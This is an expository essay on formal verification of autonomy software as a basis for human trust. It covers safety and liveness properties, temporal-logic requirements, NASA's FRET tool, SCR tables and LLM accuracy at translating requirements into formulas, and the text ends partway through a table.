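# Formal verification of autonomy software as a basis for human trust

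## The claim that proof can ground trust in autonomy software

Autonomy software is the part of a system's software that chooses actions without direct human control. It steers driverless cars, flies a drone home when the radio link drops, and picks the point where a robot arm should grip a piece of space debris. Formal verification is proof, usually by computer, that a program or a model of a program has a stated property in every behaviour it allows. Engineers have long used it on aircraft controllers and medical devices. Since 2013 researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have proposed using it to help address the lack of trust in autonomy software that is common among the people who would have to rely on it.

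Under this proposal, engineers build a mathematical model of the software and prove that the model has the properties that matter most, such as warning an operator before two drones collide. The proof is meant to justify confidence that the system meets its requirements, and that confidence is meant to justify trust. But several of these steps need evidence that no proof can supply.

### Autonomy and automation

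A thermostat acts without human help, and few people worry about whether to trust it. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) compares five machines to work out what separates a thermostat from a driverless car. The thermostat switches between two modes at a minimum and a maximum temperature, so its designer can specify every decision in advance. An automatic train shuttle usually has a fixed controller of this kind for safety, but it computes other commands as it runs, to adapt to the load. A chess robot has no precomputed controller and must choose among strategies, though the rules are fixed and the board does not change while it computes a move. A football-playing robot must do the same against moving opponents and under hard deadlines. The driverless car has the hardest task because other vehicles come and go unpredictably and traffic rules are, according to Sifakis, dynamic and hard to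 formalise.

Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. He splits it into five functions: perception, reflection (keeping an up-to-date model of the surroundings), goal management, planning, and self-adaptation. An autonomous agent performs at least one of them. A thermostat performs none, so by this definition it is automated rather than autonomous.

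The distinction matters for proof because it affects when plans are made. Every possible situation can be drawn as a point on a graph, with one set of arrows for the machine's moves and another for changes in the world. A good plan is a region of the graph that contains no bad situations, that no change in the world can lead out of, and from which the machine can steer to its target. If the graph is finite, an algorithm can compute all such plans before anyone switches the machine on, and an engineer can inspect them. For a driverless car, the graph is far too large for this, so the software looks a limited distance ahead and plans as it goes, and no theorem guarantees that a plan exists. A proof then has to address the planner itself, because there is no finished list of decisions to check.

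The Defense Science Board, a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, used a looser definition in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It counted an action as autonomous if it is automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing", so an automatic landing qualifies. It added that human operators supervise all such systems at some level. Much of the Naval Research Laboratory's work fits this definition better than Sifakis's, which limits how far the laboratory's results apply to a driverless car.

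### The vocabulary of proof

*Modeling and Specifying Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (Heitmeyer, 2013) gives this requirement for a system that controls drones under human supervision: if two drones are on a collision course, the system must notify the operator within half a second.

A formal model describes a system's behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Here it would contain variables for the drones' positions and the alert on the operator's screen, along with rules for when the alert changes. Verifying the model means proving that no run it allows contains a collision course followed by half a second without an alert. If such a run exists, a verification tool can often produce it as a counterexample. Verification covers every case within the model, rather than the single scenario covered by a test. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that the guarantee is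 only as good as the model.

Validation means checking that a specification or model captures what people intended. For example, someone has to check that "collision course" means the same thing in the model as it does to a drone operator, because a computer cannot settle that alone. Assurance, a broader term, means justified confidence that a system satisfies its requirements, whether that confidence comes from proofs, tests or years of service.

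Engineers prove several kinds of property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to show a violation. A service property requires the system to deliver a function when it is needed. Service has to be specified separately because a drone that never leaves the hangar still satisfies the safety property of never colliding. The collision alert is both a safety and a service property, since half a second of silence is enough to violate it and the operator needs the alert. Without the deadline, the operator would only have to hear about the collision course eventually, and the requirement would become a liveness property, which no finite recording can refute.

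Most proofs also rest on environment assumptions, which are conditions on the world, the hardware or the users. The proof for the collision alert may assume that position reports arrive on time and are accurate to within a few metres. If the reports stop, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the drones in the air.

These activities span the software life cycle. Engineers write requirements, build the model, prove properties of it, validate it with the people who know the job, and write or generate the program. In operation, a runtime monitor can check the running system against a formal property, and after every update, engineers have to decide what to prove again. The results then go to a certifier, often as part of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a given use.

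### Where the claim comes from

When the Defense Science Board's task force finished gathering information in October 2011, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had pushed prototypes of unmanned systems into the field. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release. Troops often first learned to use these systems in combat, and functions such as automated take-off and landing, or automatic return to base after losing the communications link, went underused.

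The task force traced part of this to software complexity. Commanders had a poor understanding of what they gained and lost by adding autonomy to a mission, and operators had to work with poorly designed machines. The task force described the problem for both groups as a lack of trust that the autonomous functions "will operate as intended in all situations".

That finding appealed to people who do proofs because a proof can cover all situations, at least within a model, which no testing programme can do. But the board instead asked for new test methods, interfaces that make the basis of a machine's decisions more apparent, and training that explicitly builds trust. It also asked the Department of Defense to develop ways of measuring users' trust, which suggests that the finding rested more on briefings and site visits than on measurement. A later summer study by the Defense Science Board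 treated building trust in autonomous systems and making them more trustworthy as separate needs.

*High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* (Heitmeyer, Pickett and colleagues, 2013), from the Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a process for building systems that need a lot of human oversight, with the control of drones as its example. Artificial intelligence methods, including a model that predicts when the operator is overloaded, would improve performance, and formal modelling would provide assurance. The longer version, *Building High Assurance Human-Centric Decision Systems* (Heitmeyer, Pickett, Leonard and colleagues, 2015), cites the board's report.

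Heitmeyer and Leonard (2015) made the step from assurance to trust explicit in their talk *Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*. They distinguished two kinds of trust, a distinction they credited to a 2014 presentation by Dan Zwillinger of the defence company Raytheon. System trust is a person's confidence that the system will behave as intended, and operational trust is their confidence that it will help with the assigned task.

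Heitmeyer and Leonard distinguish system trust from operational trust. System trust needs high assurance that the system satisfies its requirements, which formal modelling and verification provide. Operational trust needs a well-designed interface and human validation that the autonomy will help, for which they proposed simulation based on the same formal model. A system can have one kind of trust without the other. A drone controller might meet every requirement but send so many alerts that its operator switches it off. A soldier might find a robot useful every day without knowing what it does when its battery runs low.

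Their slides summarise this with arrows from a verified model to system trust and from a validated model to operational trust. The arrow from validation skips a step. Validation shows that the model captures the intended behaviour, but that behaviour can still be unhelpful. The interface has to compensate for that, and their longer statement of what operational trust needs leaves room for this. The arrow from verification is the main claim, and it omits even more steps.

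Heitmeyer and Leonard approached autonomy by way of conventional software, where they thought formal methods had already been shown to be useful. They then described a difficulty common to all cyber-physical systems, which combine computation with physical processes. Engineers must manage the dynamics, timing and concurrency of both at once. They raised human mistrust as a problem for unmanned systems in particular.

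Verification cannot address some of that mistrust. In *Obtaining Trust in Autonomous Systems*, the paper that accompanied the talk, Heitmeyer and Leonard (2015) traced growing mistrust to plans to equip vehicles with cameras, scientific instruments, and weapons such as tear gas and pepper spray. A citizen who objects to a police drone with pepper spray is objecting to its specification, and does not necessarily doubt that the drone will spray as specified.

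### The argument in seven steps

Written out in full, the argument from proof to trust goes like this:

1. The requirements are right: they state what people need from the system and what it must never do.
2. The formal model captures those requirements.
3. The model has the critical properties.
4. The program matches the model.
5. The environment assumptions hold wherever the system operates.
6. Therefore the system satisfies its requirements.
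7. Therefore people may trust it.

The middle of the argument relates three sets of runs. Let *M* be the set of runs that the model allows when the environment assumptions hold, *S* the set that the real system can produce in the field, and *P* the set that have the property. Verifying the model proves that *M* ⊆ *P*. If the program matches the model and the assumptions hold, then *S* ⊆ *M*. Therefore *S* ⊆ *P*, which means that every run in the field has the property. Nobody disputes this inference, but there are doubts about whether *S* ⊆ *M* holds for a physical machine and whether *P* is the set of runs that people wanted.

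**The requirements (step 1).** Proof gives no direct support at this step, and errors here can be deadly. In a 2013 talk, Heitmeyer described an American soldier in Afghanistan who used a GPS receiver to set the coordinates of an air strike. He saw the low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The battery change had reset the coordinates to the receiver's own location, and the soldier and three comrades died. The designers had intended this reset, so a proof that the software conformed to its design would have succeeded.

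Formal modelling does help indirectly, because an exact language leaves less room for confusion. When engineers turned the requirements for a fault-handling module on the International Space Station into a formal model, they found two serious errors in under a week. In one, the document had swapped the actions required in two modes. In another case Heitmeyer described, two independent teams had already reviewed the requirements for a Navy aircraft's flight program by hand, but an automated check of 36 function definitions still found 17 missing cases. A person still has to decide what the requirements should say for the cases a check finds missing.

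People who know the task need to validate the model (step 2). Heitmeyer and Leonard linked their model of a Navy bomb-disposal vehicle to a three-dimensional simulator and saw the vehicle return home with the explosive instead of unloading it first. A property check during the simulation flagged the error, but only because someone had already specified the property that the vehicle violated.

**The properties (step 3).** Proof works as its advocates promise at this step. One of the laboratory's cases was a weapons control panel, a program of about 30,000 lines. The engineers first had to cut the contractor's specification from more than 250 variables to 55. They then used model checking, in which a computer explores the states a model can reach, and found that the specification violated all six of the safety properties they examined. They replayed the counterexamples in a simulator in case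 the simplification had produced false alarms.

**The program (step 4).** Proof can also connect code to the model, though this takes more work. For a cryptographic device that had to keep data of different classifications apart, the laboratory's team delivered a formal model, a proof that the model met its security properties, and a demonstration that the C code conformed to the model. Without such a link, software can still fail to implement a sound requirement. In 2010 a Navy Fire Scout drone lost contact with its operators. Its software should have flown it straight back to the airfield, but the drone flew into restricted airspace near Washington, and the Navy then grounded all six of its Fire Scouts.

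**The environment (step 5).** A proof takes assumptions about the environment as premises, so it cannot be evidence for them. That evidence has to come from measurement, physical tests and monitoring in operation. These assumptions are also the premises most likely to stop being true, because a system can leave the conditions its designers assumed even if its code stays the same.

Several research groups have responded by mixing kinds of evidence. *IDDMBSE* (2026), a proposed framework for engineering autonomous systems, combines model checking with runtime monitors and with simulations that estimate failure rates for the parts where formal models are intractable. The reasoning is that formal models quickly lose fidelity, tests cannot guarantee the absence of faults, and monitoring alone does not constrain the design. This seems sensible, but if the evidence for one component is an estimated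 failure rate with a confidence bound, the conclusion about the whole system in step 6 can no longer have the certainty of a theorem.

The conclusion also applies only to the version of the software that was verified. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a common gap in which a developer changes the system and nothing automatically triggers a new verification. The assurance case then still cites a proof about the old version.

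**Trust (step 7).** The last step differs in kind from the others, and whether it holds depends on what "may" means. If it means that people would be justified in relying on the system, the step is reasonable, provided they rely on it only for the properties in question and under the stated assumptions. This is called calibrated trust, or trust that matches what the system can do. If "may" means that people will come to trust the system, the step is a prediction about psychology and does not follow logically.

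Tate, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, rejects the predictive reading. He argues that designers cannot "build in" any important kind of trust through design choices and testing, because each kind needs further deliberate action. He is writing about design and testing in general, but the same objection applies to a proof that stays in a developer's files. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* adds that the system has to be safe and the human also has to see it as safe. Experiments are needed to find out whether a proof helps people see that.

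### What remains unresolved

More than a decade after the board's finding, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that the issue of assurance for autonomous systems "remains unresolved". Their report came out of a June 2024 workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands, attended by 30 people, mostly researchers in formal methods and robotics. They blame the uncertainty that comes from putting systems with sophisticated reasoning into complex environments. They think much current practice copies what engineers do for ordinary cyber-physical systems, and that true autonomy needs a step change in how engineers understand and apply verification.

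The report divides most of the specific challenges into external and internal ones. The external challenges are to model an unpredictable physical world and components whose workings nobody can inspect, and to produce evidence that satisfies certifiers and the public. The internal challenges come from how developers build the system. Symbolic methods, in which software reasons with explicit rules, are often easier to verify, but machine learning usually scales better. Teams of robots that reconfigure themselves add to the difficulty. The report also concedes that many of its points apply to conventional systems, though they matter more when a machine decides with little or no human oversight.

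The eleven case studies behind the workshop roughly indicate where the seven-step argument is weakest. In about seven of them, the main open problem is the gap between the model or test bench and the field. For example, currents disturb an underwater vehicle, homes change around a domestic robot, and a warehouse benchmark falls short of a real factory. The debris-gripping robot had this problem despite careful engineering. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, formalised them, proved properties with a program verifier and added runtime monitors, which caught the faults they injected. Tests on physical hardware still exposed limitations where the requirements had appeared satisfactory in simulation.

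## Writing safety and service requirements that can be checked

Besides the half-second collision alert, the Naval Research Laboratory's drone example requires the system to notify the operator within one second if a drone has no assigned target. Heitmeyer and Leonard list both on their slides as safety properties to check. Both requirements set exact time limits, but a computer cannot check them until someone decides, for example, how near a miss counts as a collision course and whether a single beep is enough to notify the operator.

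### From sentences to formulas

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A formula is true or false of a run, meaning the sequence of states that a system passes through. Its smallest parts are propositions, such as "drones 1 and 2 are on a collision course", which are true in some states and false in others. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a widely used version. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) defines its main operators roughly as follows:

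- "Always *p*", written G *p*, requires *p* at every step.
- "Eventually *p*", written F *p*, requires *p* at some step, now or later.
- "*p* until *q*", written *p* U *q*, requires *q* at some step and *p* at every step before it.

Plain LTL has steps but no seconds. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines: "within *t*", written F≤t *p*, requires *p* at some moment no more than *t* from now. With that operator, both drone requirements fit a standard pattern called *Bounded Response*, in which one event must always follow another within a fixed delay:

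```
G ( course(i,j) → F≤0.5 alert(i,j) )
G ( no_target(i) → F≤1 target_alert(i) )
```

The arrow means "if … then". The upper formula requires that at every moment when drones *i* and *j* are on a collision course, the operator gets an alert about those two drones within the next half second.

Small choices in a formula change what the system has to do. If one proposition, "alert", covered the whole fleet, a warning about drones 1 and 2 would also satisfy the requirement for drones 3 and 4. The formula also applies at every moment of a collision course, so an alert for a three-second course has to stay on or repeat. An engineer who wants one beep at the start needs a different formula, triggered only when the collision-course proposition changes from false to true.

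"Collision course" must also be defined with numbers. It might mean that, at their present speeds and headings, the drones would pass within 50 metres of each other in the next 30 seconds. A formula in signal temporal logic can include such numerical limits on distance and time. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must back away from an obstacle and stay at least 1.5 metres from it for 30 seconds.

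### Safety, liveness and service

The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that brings the run into the set. In symbols, where σ is an infinite run, σᵢ its first *i* states, α a finite beginning and β an infinite continuation:

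```
Safety:    for every σ not in P, there is an i such that for every β, σᵢβ is not in P
Liveness:  for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P
```

By this definition the collision requirement is a safety property, because once half a second has passed without a required alert, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. Without the deadline, the formula would be G(course → F alert), which is a liveness property because the alert could still come after any delay. Alpern and Schneider give "guaranteed service", in which the system eventually satisfies every request, as an example of liveness.

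The argument about the deadline assumes that time keeps advancing. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response with a time limit has many characteristics of safety, and he explained this by defining safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. A badly built model could take steps of a quarter of a second, an eighth, a sixteenth, and so on forever, so its clock would never reach half a second and the alert would never fall due.

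By the same test, the no-target requirement is a safety property, because one second of silence violates it. But its purpose is service, since a drone endangers nobody by being idle and the operator needs the alert to put it to work. The laboratory's label is still right in the technical sense, where "safety" describes a requirement's logical form rather than its purpose. Alpern and Schneider note that a safety proof rests on showing that some condition always holds, whereas a liveness proof has to show continued progress towards a goal. Adding a deadline therefore lets engineers prove a service requirement with the methods for safety.

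Stating an explicit time limit also guards against a common misreading. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read "eventually" as if it implied a limit. It doesn't, so a system required to "eventually" alert the operator meets that requirement even if it does so after the crash.

Requirements that only forbid things are too weak on their own, because the drone that never leaves the hangar satisfies them. The two alert requirements only demand alerts, so a system that displays every possible alert all the time satisfies both formulas. To rule this out, engineers must add a requirement that an alert appears only if the drones it names were on a collision course a moment earlier.

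The balance between safety and service is sometimes harder to write down. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* describes a driverless car in a busy market square, where people wander across the road. Waiting until the way is clear is safest, but the car may make better progress by creeping forward. A service requirement such as "whenever the way is clear, move off within two seconds" would not help, because the way may never be clear. The engineers would have to specify how the car may creep among pedestrians, and they cannot use logic to decide how much risk to accept.

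### Assumptions and guarantees

No drone system can meet the collision requirement without timely information from its surroundings. If position reports arrive every 0.6 seconds, a collision course could begin just after one report, and the software could not detect it until the next, after the deadline had passed. The software could meet the deadline only by raising false alarms.

The usual remedy is the assumption/guarantee form, which Farrell and colleagues describe as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. The engineer writes "if the assumptions hold, then the system guarantees the property". Here the assumption might be that an accurate report on every drone arrives every tenth of a second, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to detect the problem and display the alert.

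People often leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to state. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* describes a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A synthesis tool, which tries to construct a controller directly from the specification, reported that no controller could meet this one. The specification did not rule out walls that move and hit the robot. The result changed once the engineers added the assumption that walls stay still.

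Each assumption also weakens the requirement. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so if the position reports stop, the drone software satisfies the formula whatever it does. A separate requirement must cover this failure, perhaps that the operator gets a warning when no report has arrived for 0.3 seconds. Requirements for cars also depend on assumptions about other drivers. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should not pull out if that would make another driver slow down, and checking a car against that rule requires an assumption about how the other driver will behave.

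### Structured English and FRET

Many of the people who know what a system should do cannot read temporal logic. The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), open-source software from NASA's Ames Research Center, lets them write in a restricted English called FRETISH and translates the result. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, places it in the middle of the spectrum from natural language to full formalisation. A FRETISH sentence has seven parts, of which only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. With a clock that ticks ten times a second, the collision requirement for drones 1 and 2 looks like this:

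| Part | Purpose | Collision requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes in which the requirement applies | in flight_mode |
| Condition | The trigger | whenever course_1_2 |
| Component | The part of the system responsible | Control_System |
| Shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the response must be | (empty) |
| Timing | When the response must come | within 5 ticks |
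| Response | What must become true | satisfy alert_1_2 |

The engineer first copies the original sentence into a comment field, to keep it next to its translation, and then types the FRETISH version. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), FRET then explains the requirement in words and provides a diagram and a simulator for trying out particular runs. It also generates two kinds of formula. One describes what happens from each moment onward, like the formulas above, and the other refers only to the past, which suits a program that monitors a running system. FRET can also turn requirements into contracts that another tool, CoCoSim, checks while a Simulink model of the system runs.

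Word choice matters even in restricted English. "Whenever" applies at every moment when the condition is true, while "upon" applies only when it becomes true, as with the single beep. If the engineer leaves the timing blank, FRET treats it as "eventually", so a requirement with a forgotten deadline becomes a liveness property. FRETISH also lacks logical quantifiers, so it cannot express "for every pair of drones", and a fleet of ten drones would need 45 copies of the collision requirement. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports the lack of quantifiers as a limitation in work on an aircraft engine controller. The industrial partner on that project nevertheless found FRET very easy to use and valued it because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement.

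*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) shows how much thought it takes to write requirements that can be checked. The team formalised 146 requirements, all derived from a hazard analysis, for a robot that helps people get dressed. The work took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. Some requirements combined several duties. One called for tracking the user's position and for an alert at a boundary "and/or" an emergency stop, so the team split it into three. Others repeated the same requirement under different hazards, and the final set had 117 distinct ones.

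The team also had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became five ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The numbers came from the expert's experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory. They make the requirements checkable and also easier to question. For example, a robot that misses one in ten possible collisions would satisfy the collision requirement.

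### Faults in requirements and how they show

An automatic consistency checker can find some faults before anyone builds the system. The Naval Research Laboratory's tools represent a model as tables, with rows for the possible cases. The checker reports a violation of disjointness if two rows give different results for the same case, and a violation of completeness if some case has no row. Heitmeyer and Leonard generate their models from example scenarios. They point out that such models are inherently incomplete, so they rely on the checker to find the missing cases.

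A list of temporal formulas gives less protection against missing cases. If nobody has written a requirement for lost radio contact, losing contact violates no formula, and the omission makes the list easier to satisfy. Engineers have to find these gaps in other ways, such as through the hazard analysis behind the dressing robot's requirements.

Conflicts between formulas are easier for a machine to find. In the simplest case, no run satisfies all the formulas, and a solver can report the contradiction. More often, some runs satisfy them all, but the environment can force the system to break one of them. The set is then unrealisable, meaning that no program could satisfy all the formulas under every possible behaviour of the environment.

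Chakraborty and colleagues found a conflict of this kind with FRET's realisability checker. One requirement was that the robot confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk. Another was that it use more than one mode of communication before confirming if a spoken command was incomplete. If an incomplete command is also ambiguous, the robot has to confirm immediately but also use more than one mode of communication first. The team proposed a revised requirement but did not report whether the new set passed the check.

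Unrealisability can also reveal a missing assumption, as with the moving walls. In four of the six categories of dressing requirements, the checker reported problems at the first moment of a run because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. The checker timed out on several groups of requirements. It also ignores probabilities, so it treated a response required nine times in ten as always required.

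The most deceptive fault makes a requirement pass because its trigger never occurs. Suppose every drone in the model starts with a target and no rule ever takes one away. Then "no target" is never true, and the requirement to raise an alert when a drone has no target holds even if the software has no code for the alert. Logicians call this vacuous truth. An engineer can detect it by having the tool try to prove that the trigger never occurs. If that proof succeeds, the original result is no evidence that the alert works.

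### Translation by language models

Writing formulas takes scarce expertise, so researchers have tried using large language models to do it. The results depend heavily on the material. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, used 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. When they asked GPT-4o to translate the requirements directly, 43.8% of the formulas were right, although the model identified 98.5% of the propositions. It tended to lose the structure, for instance by translating "unless" as "not". They then had the model break each sentence into a tree of nested parts and used fixed rules to assemble the formula, which raised accuracy to 88.4%. The 13 remaining errors came from vague or incomplete requirements, such as one that called for action "as soon as possible", which the model translated as "eventually".

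More recent models do better without such help. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The models had the most trouble with short sentences about permission. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong translation had the form "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". When either condition holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the system permits the forbidden override.

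Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a much larger test from 1,475 formulas. They generated the formulas at random, turned them into English by fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the sentences. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% of the sentences back into formulas correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 63%, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. Many of the sentences are probably more convoluted than anything an engineer would write, so these scores are a poor estimate for ordinary requirements. But Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48% correctly when the team turned the formulas into more natural instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions. The later steps were far more reliable. The team's software produced a working controller for 97% of the correctly translated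 instructions that it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

Models released since these tests would probably score higher. More importantly, the tests include few requirements like the two for the drones. Ma and colleagues excluded sentences with explicit deadlines because plain LTL cannot express them, and *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that most work on translation leaves out physical units and numerical thresholds.

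Wrong translations are also hard to spot, because they are usually valid formulas. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed output 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas had the intended meaning. A syntax check would have caught few of the errors, and people misread formulas too. Bayat and colleagues therefore translate each formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to approve the sentence before the software builds a controller. Another option is to have the model first write FRETISH, which engineers can read. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) reports that in one project this was significantly more accurate than translating directly into temporal logic.

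### Requirements that resist formal statement

Some requirements stay vague no matter how good the translator is. Under Rule 163 of the Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly but not "cut in". An engineer could replace this with a minimum gap and a maximum delay, but the right numbers depend on speed, weather and the other driver. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* points out that learners spend much of their driving lessons on such special cases, and that much of the driving test checks whether they interpret these cases uniformly.

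A requirement may also refer to facts that the software can only estimate from its sensors. For example, "drones 1 and 2 are on a collision course" refers to the actual drones in the air. If the engineer uses the software's estimate as the trigger, a collision course that the sensors miss never triggers the requirement, and the proof still succeeds. The dressing robot's requirement avoids this by distinguishing potential collisions from detected ones and specifying the probability that a potential collision is detected. But that probability, 0.9, has a definite meaning only for a stated range of users, clothes and lighting.

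For images, there may be no definition to write down. Radiologists have never fully codified how they read a scan, so developers often specify a diagnostic system by its agreement with experts. But a system can agree closely with experts for the wrong reasons, as some software for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays did by relying on irrelevant features of the images.

Social, legal and ethical rules often have a simple logical form with an open-ended list of exceptions. Suppose a rescue robot must ask injured people for consent before filming them. The basic rule is easy to write as a formula, but it gets harder when someone is unconscious, is a child, or refuses when a doctor needs the pictures to help. Researchers call these SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural), and *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* argues that designers should include them from the start. Fairness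 is even harder to specify because some of its many formal definitions conflict, so no system can satisfy them all. An engineer can prove that a system meets one definition, but somebody has to choose that definition first, and people who fare worse under it may reasonably dispute the choice.

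## Building the formal model

A formula for the half-second collision alert specifies what must happen, but not how the drones fly or how the software reacts to them. To prove that the alert always appears, engineers also need a formal model of that behaviour. Heitmeyer and Leonard describe such models as rare in software practice. Many practitioners find formal notations hard to understand and apply, and doubt that the models scale or are worth their cost. Existing models often use languages whose meaning is not precisely defined, or describe the system at too low a level.

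Engineers can base a formal model on what a system should do or on what an existing program does. If they write the model from the requirements, derive it from scenarios or draw it in a robotics language, they can find mistakes before anyone writes code, but they still have to show that the finished program matches the model. If they translate the program into a model, or learn one by running the program, the model matches the program closely from the start. But it also contains the program's bugs, so someone still has to state separately what the software should do.

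### Writing a model by hand

Selvaraj (2020) studied lane-change software at Zenuity, a developer of self-driving systems, in the thesis *On Provably Correct Decision-Making for Automated Driving*. Selvaraj describes manual modelling as expensive, prone to human error and even intractable for large systems. Driving software also changes often, and each change can leave the model out of date.

Building a formal model can take modest effort when the specification is stable. Heitmeyer reports in *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements* (2007) that it took one person-month to model the contractor's specification of the Navy's weapons control panel, find errors in it with tools and build a working prototype.

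Writing the model can also expose errors in the requirements before anyone proves anything. The space station module mentioned earlier handled failures in the rotary joint of a thermal radiator. When something failed, it had to send a notification, sound one of two alarms, or both. Heitmeyer reports that the modellers had two requirements documents and one expert to consult. Writing the model exposed the swapped actions and a second serious error, "implementation bias", in which the document prescribed a particular way to build the software instead of stating only the required behaviour.

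A careful reader might have found both errors without formal notation, but nobody ran that comparison. Still, the writer of a formal table has to decide on an action for each mode, which encourages careful reading. *Formal methods for verification and validation of partial specifications*, a case study of failure-handling requirements on the station, also concluded that formalising a specification gives valuable insights. At Rockwell Aviation, engineers found 24 errors in the requirements for a flight guidance system. They found a third while constructing the model, a third by running a consistency checker, and a third in simulation.

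Language models can take over some of the writing. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested how well 25 open-weight models could turn plain-language descriptions of 26 systems into TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step. Only 8.6% of the results passed a model checker under the best of four prompting strategies. The other three scored zero because of problems such as missing modules, which may reflect the set-up as much as the models' understanding. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) found that stronger models were markedly better at turning Python programs into TLA+, so the 8.6% is a poor guide to the best systems now available. A generated formal model can also pass the checker but describe the wrong system. The literature review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) includes work in which researchers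 corrected the generated models by hand before checking them.

### From scenarios to tables

The Naval Research Laboratory's method starts from scenarios because many engineers already write them. A scenario is "a partial story", as Uchitel, Kramer and Magee put it in *Synthesis of Behavioral Models from Scenarios*, about how the system, its users and its surroundings interact. Engineers often draw one as a message sequence chart, which shows who sends what to whom and in what order. According to Heitmeyer, these charts have no variables for the system's state, no way to express conditions on a step and no clear rule for combining several charts. The laboratory therefore asks engineers for three things:

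- Event sequence charts, which look like message sequence charts and describe the individual scenarios.
- A mode diagram, which shows the system's modes and the possible changes between them. Numbered labels link it to the charts, so the algorithm knows where each scenario belongs.
- A scenario constraint, which contains the initial values, the constants, the assumptions about the environment and the properties that the system should have.

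The laboratory's standard small example is a controller that adds coolant to a nuclear reactor when the water pressure drops too low. An operator can override the controller with a switch called Block and cancel the override with a switch called Reset. An engineer might draw one chart in which the pressure drops and the controller starts the coolant, and another in which the operator turns on Block first and the coolant stays off.

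From the scenarios, the engineer identifies the monitored variables (the pressure and the two switches), the controlled variable (coolant on or off), the modes, and the events that cause changes. An algorithm then assembles two kinds of function, where *M* is the set of modes and *E* the set of events:

```
Next mode:                    F  : M × E → M
Controlled variable c:        Fc : M × E → possible values of c
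```

The tool displays these functions as tables in a notation called SCR, for Software Cost Reduction, which the laboratory has developed since the late 1970s. This is the table for the controller's modes, where Low and Permit are two pressure thresholds and Permit is the higher one:

| Current mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| TooLow | Pressure rises to Low or above | Permitted |
| Permitted | Pressure rises to Permit or above | High |
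| Permitted | Pressure falls below Low | TooLow |
| High | Pressure falls below Permit | Permitted |

An event is a change, so its definition has to compare two successive states. SCR writes @T(*c*) for the moment when condition *c* becomes true, and can add a further condition *d*:

```
@T(c) WHEN d   =   (not c) and c′ and d
```

Here *c*′ is the value of *c* in the new state, and *c* and *d* are values in the old state. For example, "@T(Block = On) WHEN Reset = Off" describes an operator turning on Block while Reset is off. In the two lower-pressure modes, this event overrides the coolant.

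Heitmeyer and Leonard chose tables as the output because developers have trouble creating them but can easily extend and modify them. *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems* credits one colleague with building the prototype tool and another with applying it to unmanned ground vehicles. Their evidence comes from demonstrations, which are too limited to show how much effort the method would save on a large project.

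Timing needs separate treatment because the original SCR model describes an ideal system that reacts without delay or measurement error. Engineers add deadlines and accuracy requirements later. *From Scenarios to Timed Automata*, by Saeedloei and Kluźniak, instead puts times into the scenarios and synthesises a state machine with clocks from them. This machine has no loops, so it suits a bounded episode, such as a single collision alert, better than a whole flight.

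### Gaps and overlaps

In the finished tables, a consistency checker looks for errors that would be errors in any system. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996), show it at work on a deliberately faulty table for the coolant. Slightly simplified, the table looks like this:

| Mode | Coolant is off if | Coolant is on if |
|---|---|---|
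| High or Permitted | Always | Never |
| TooLow | Overridden | Overridden |

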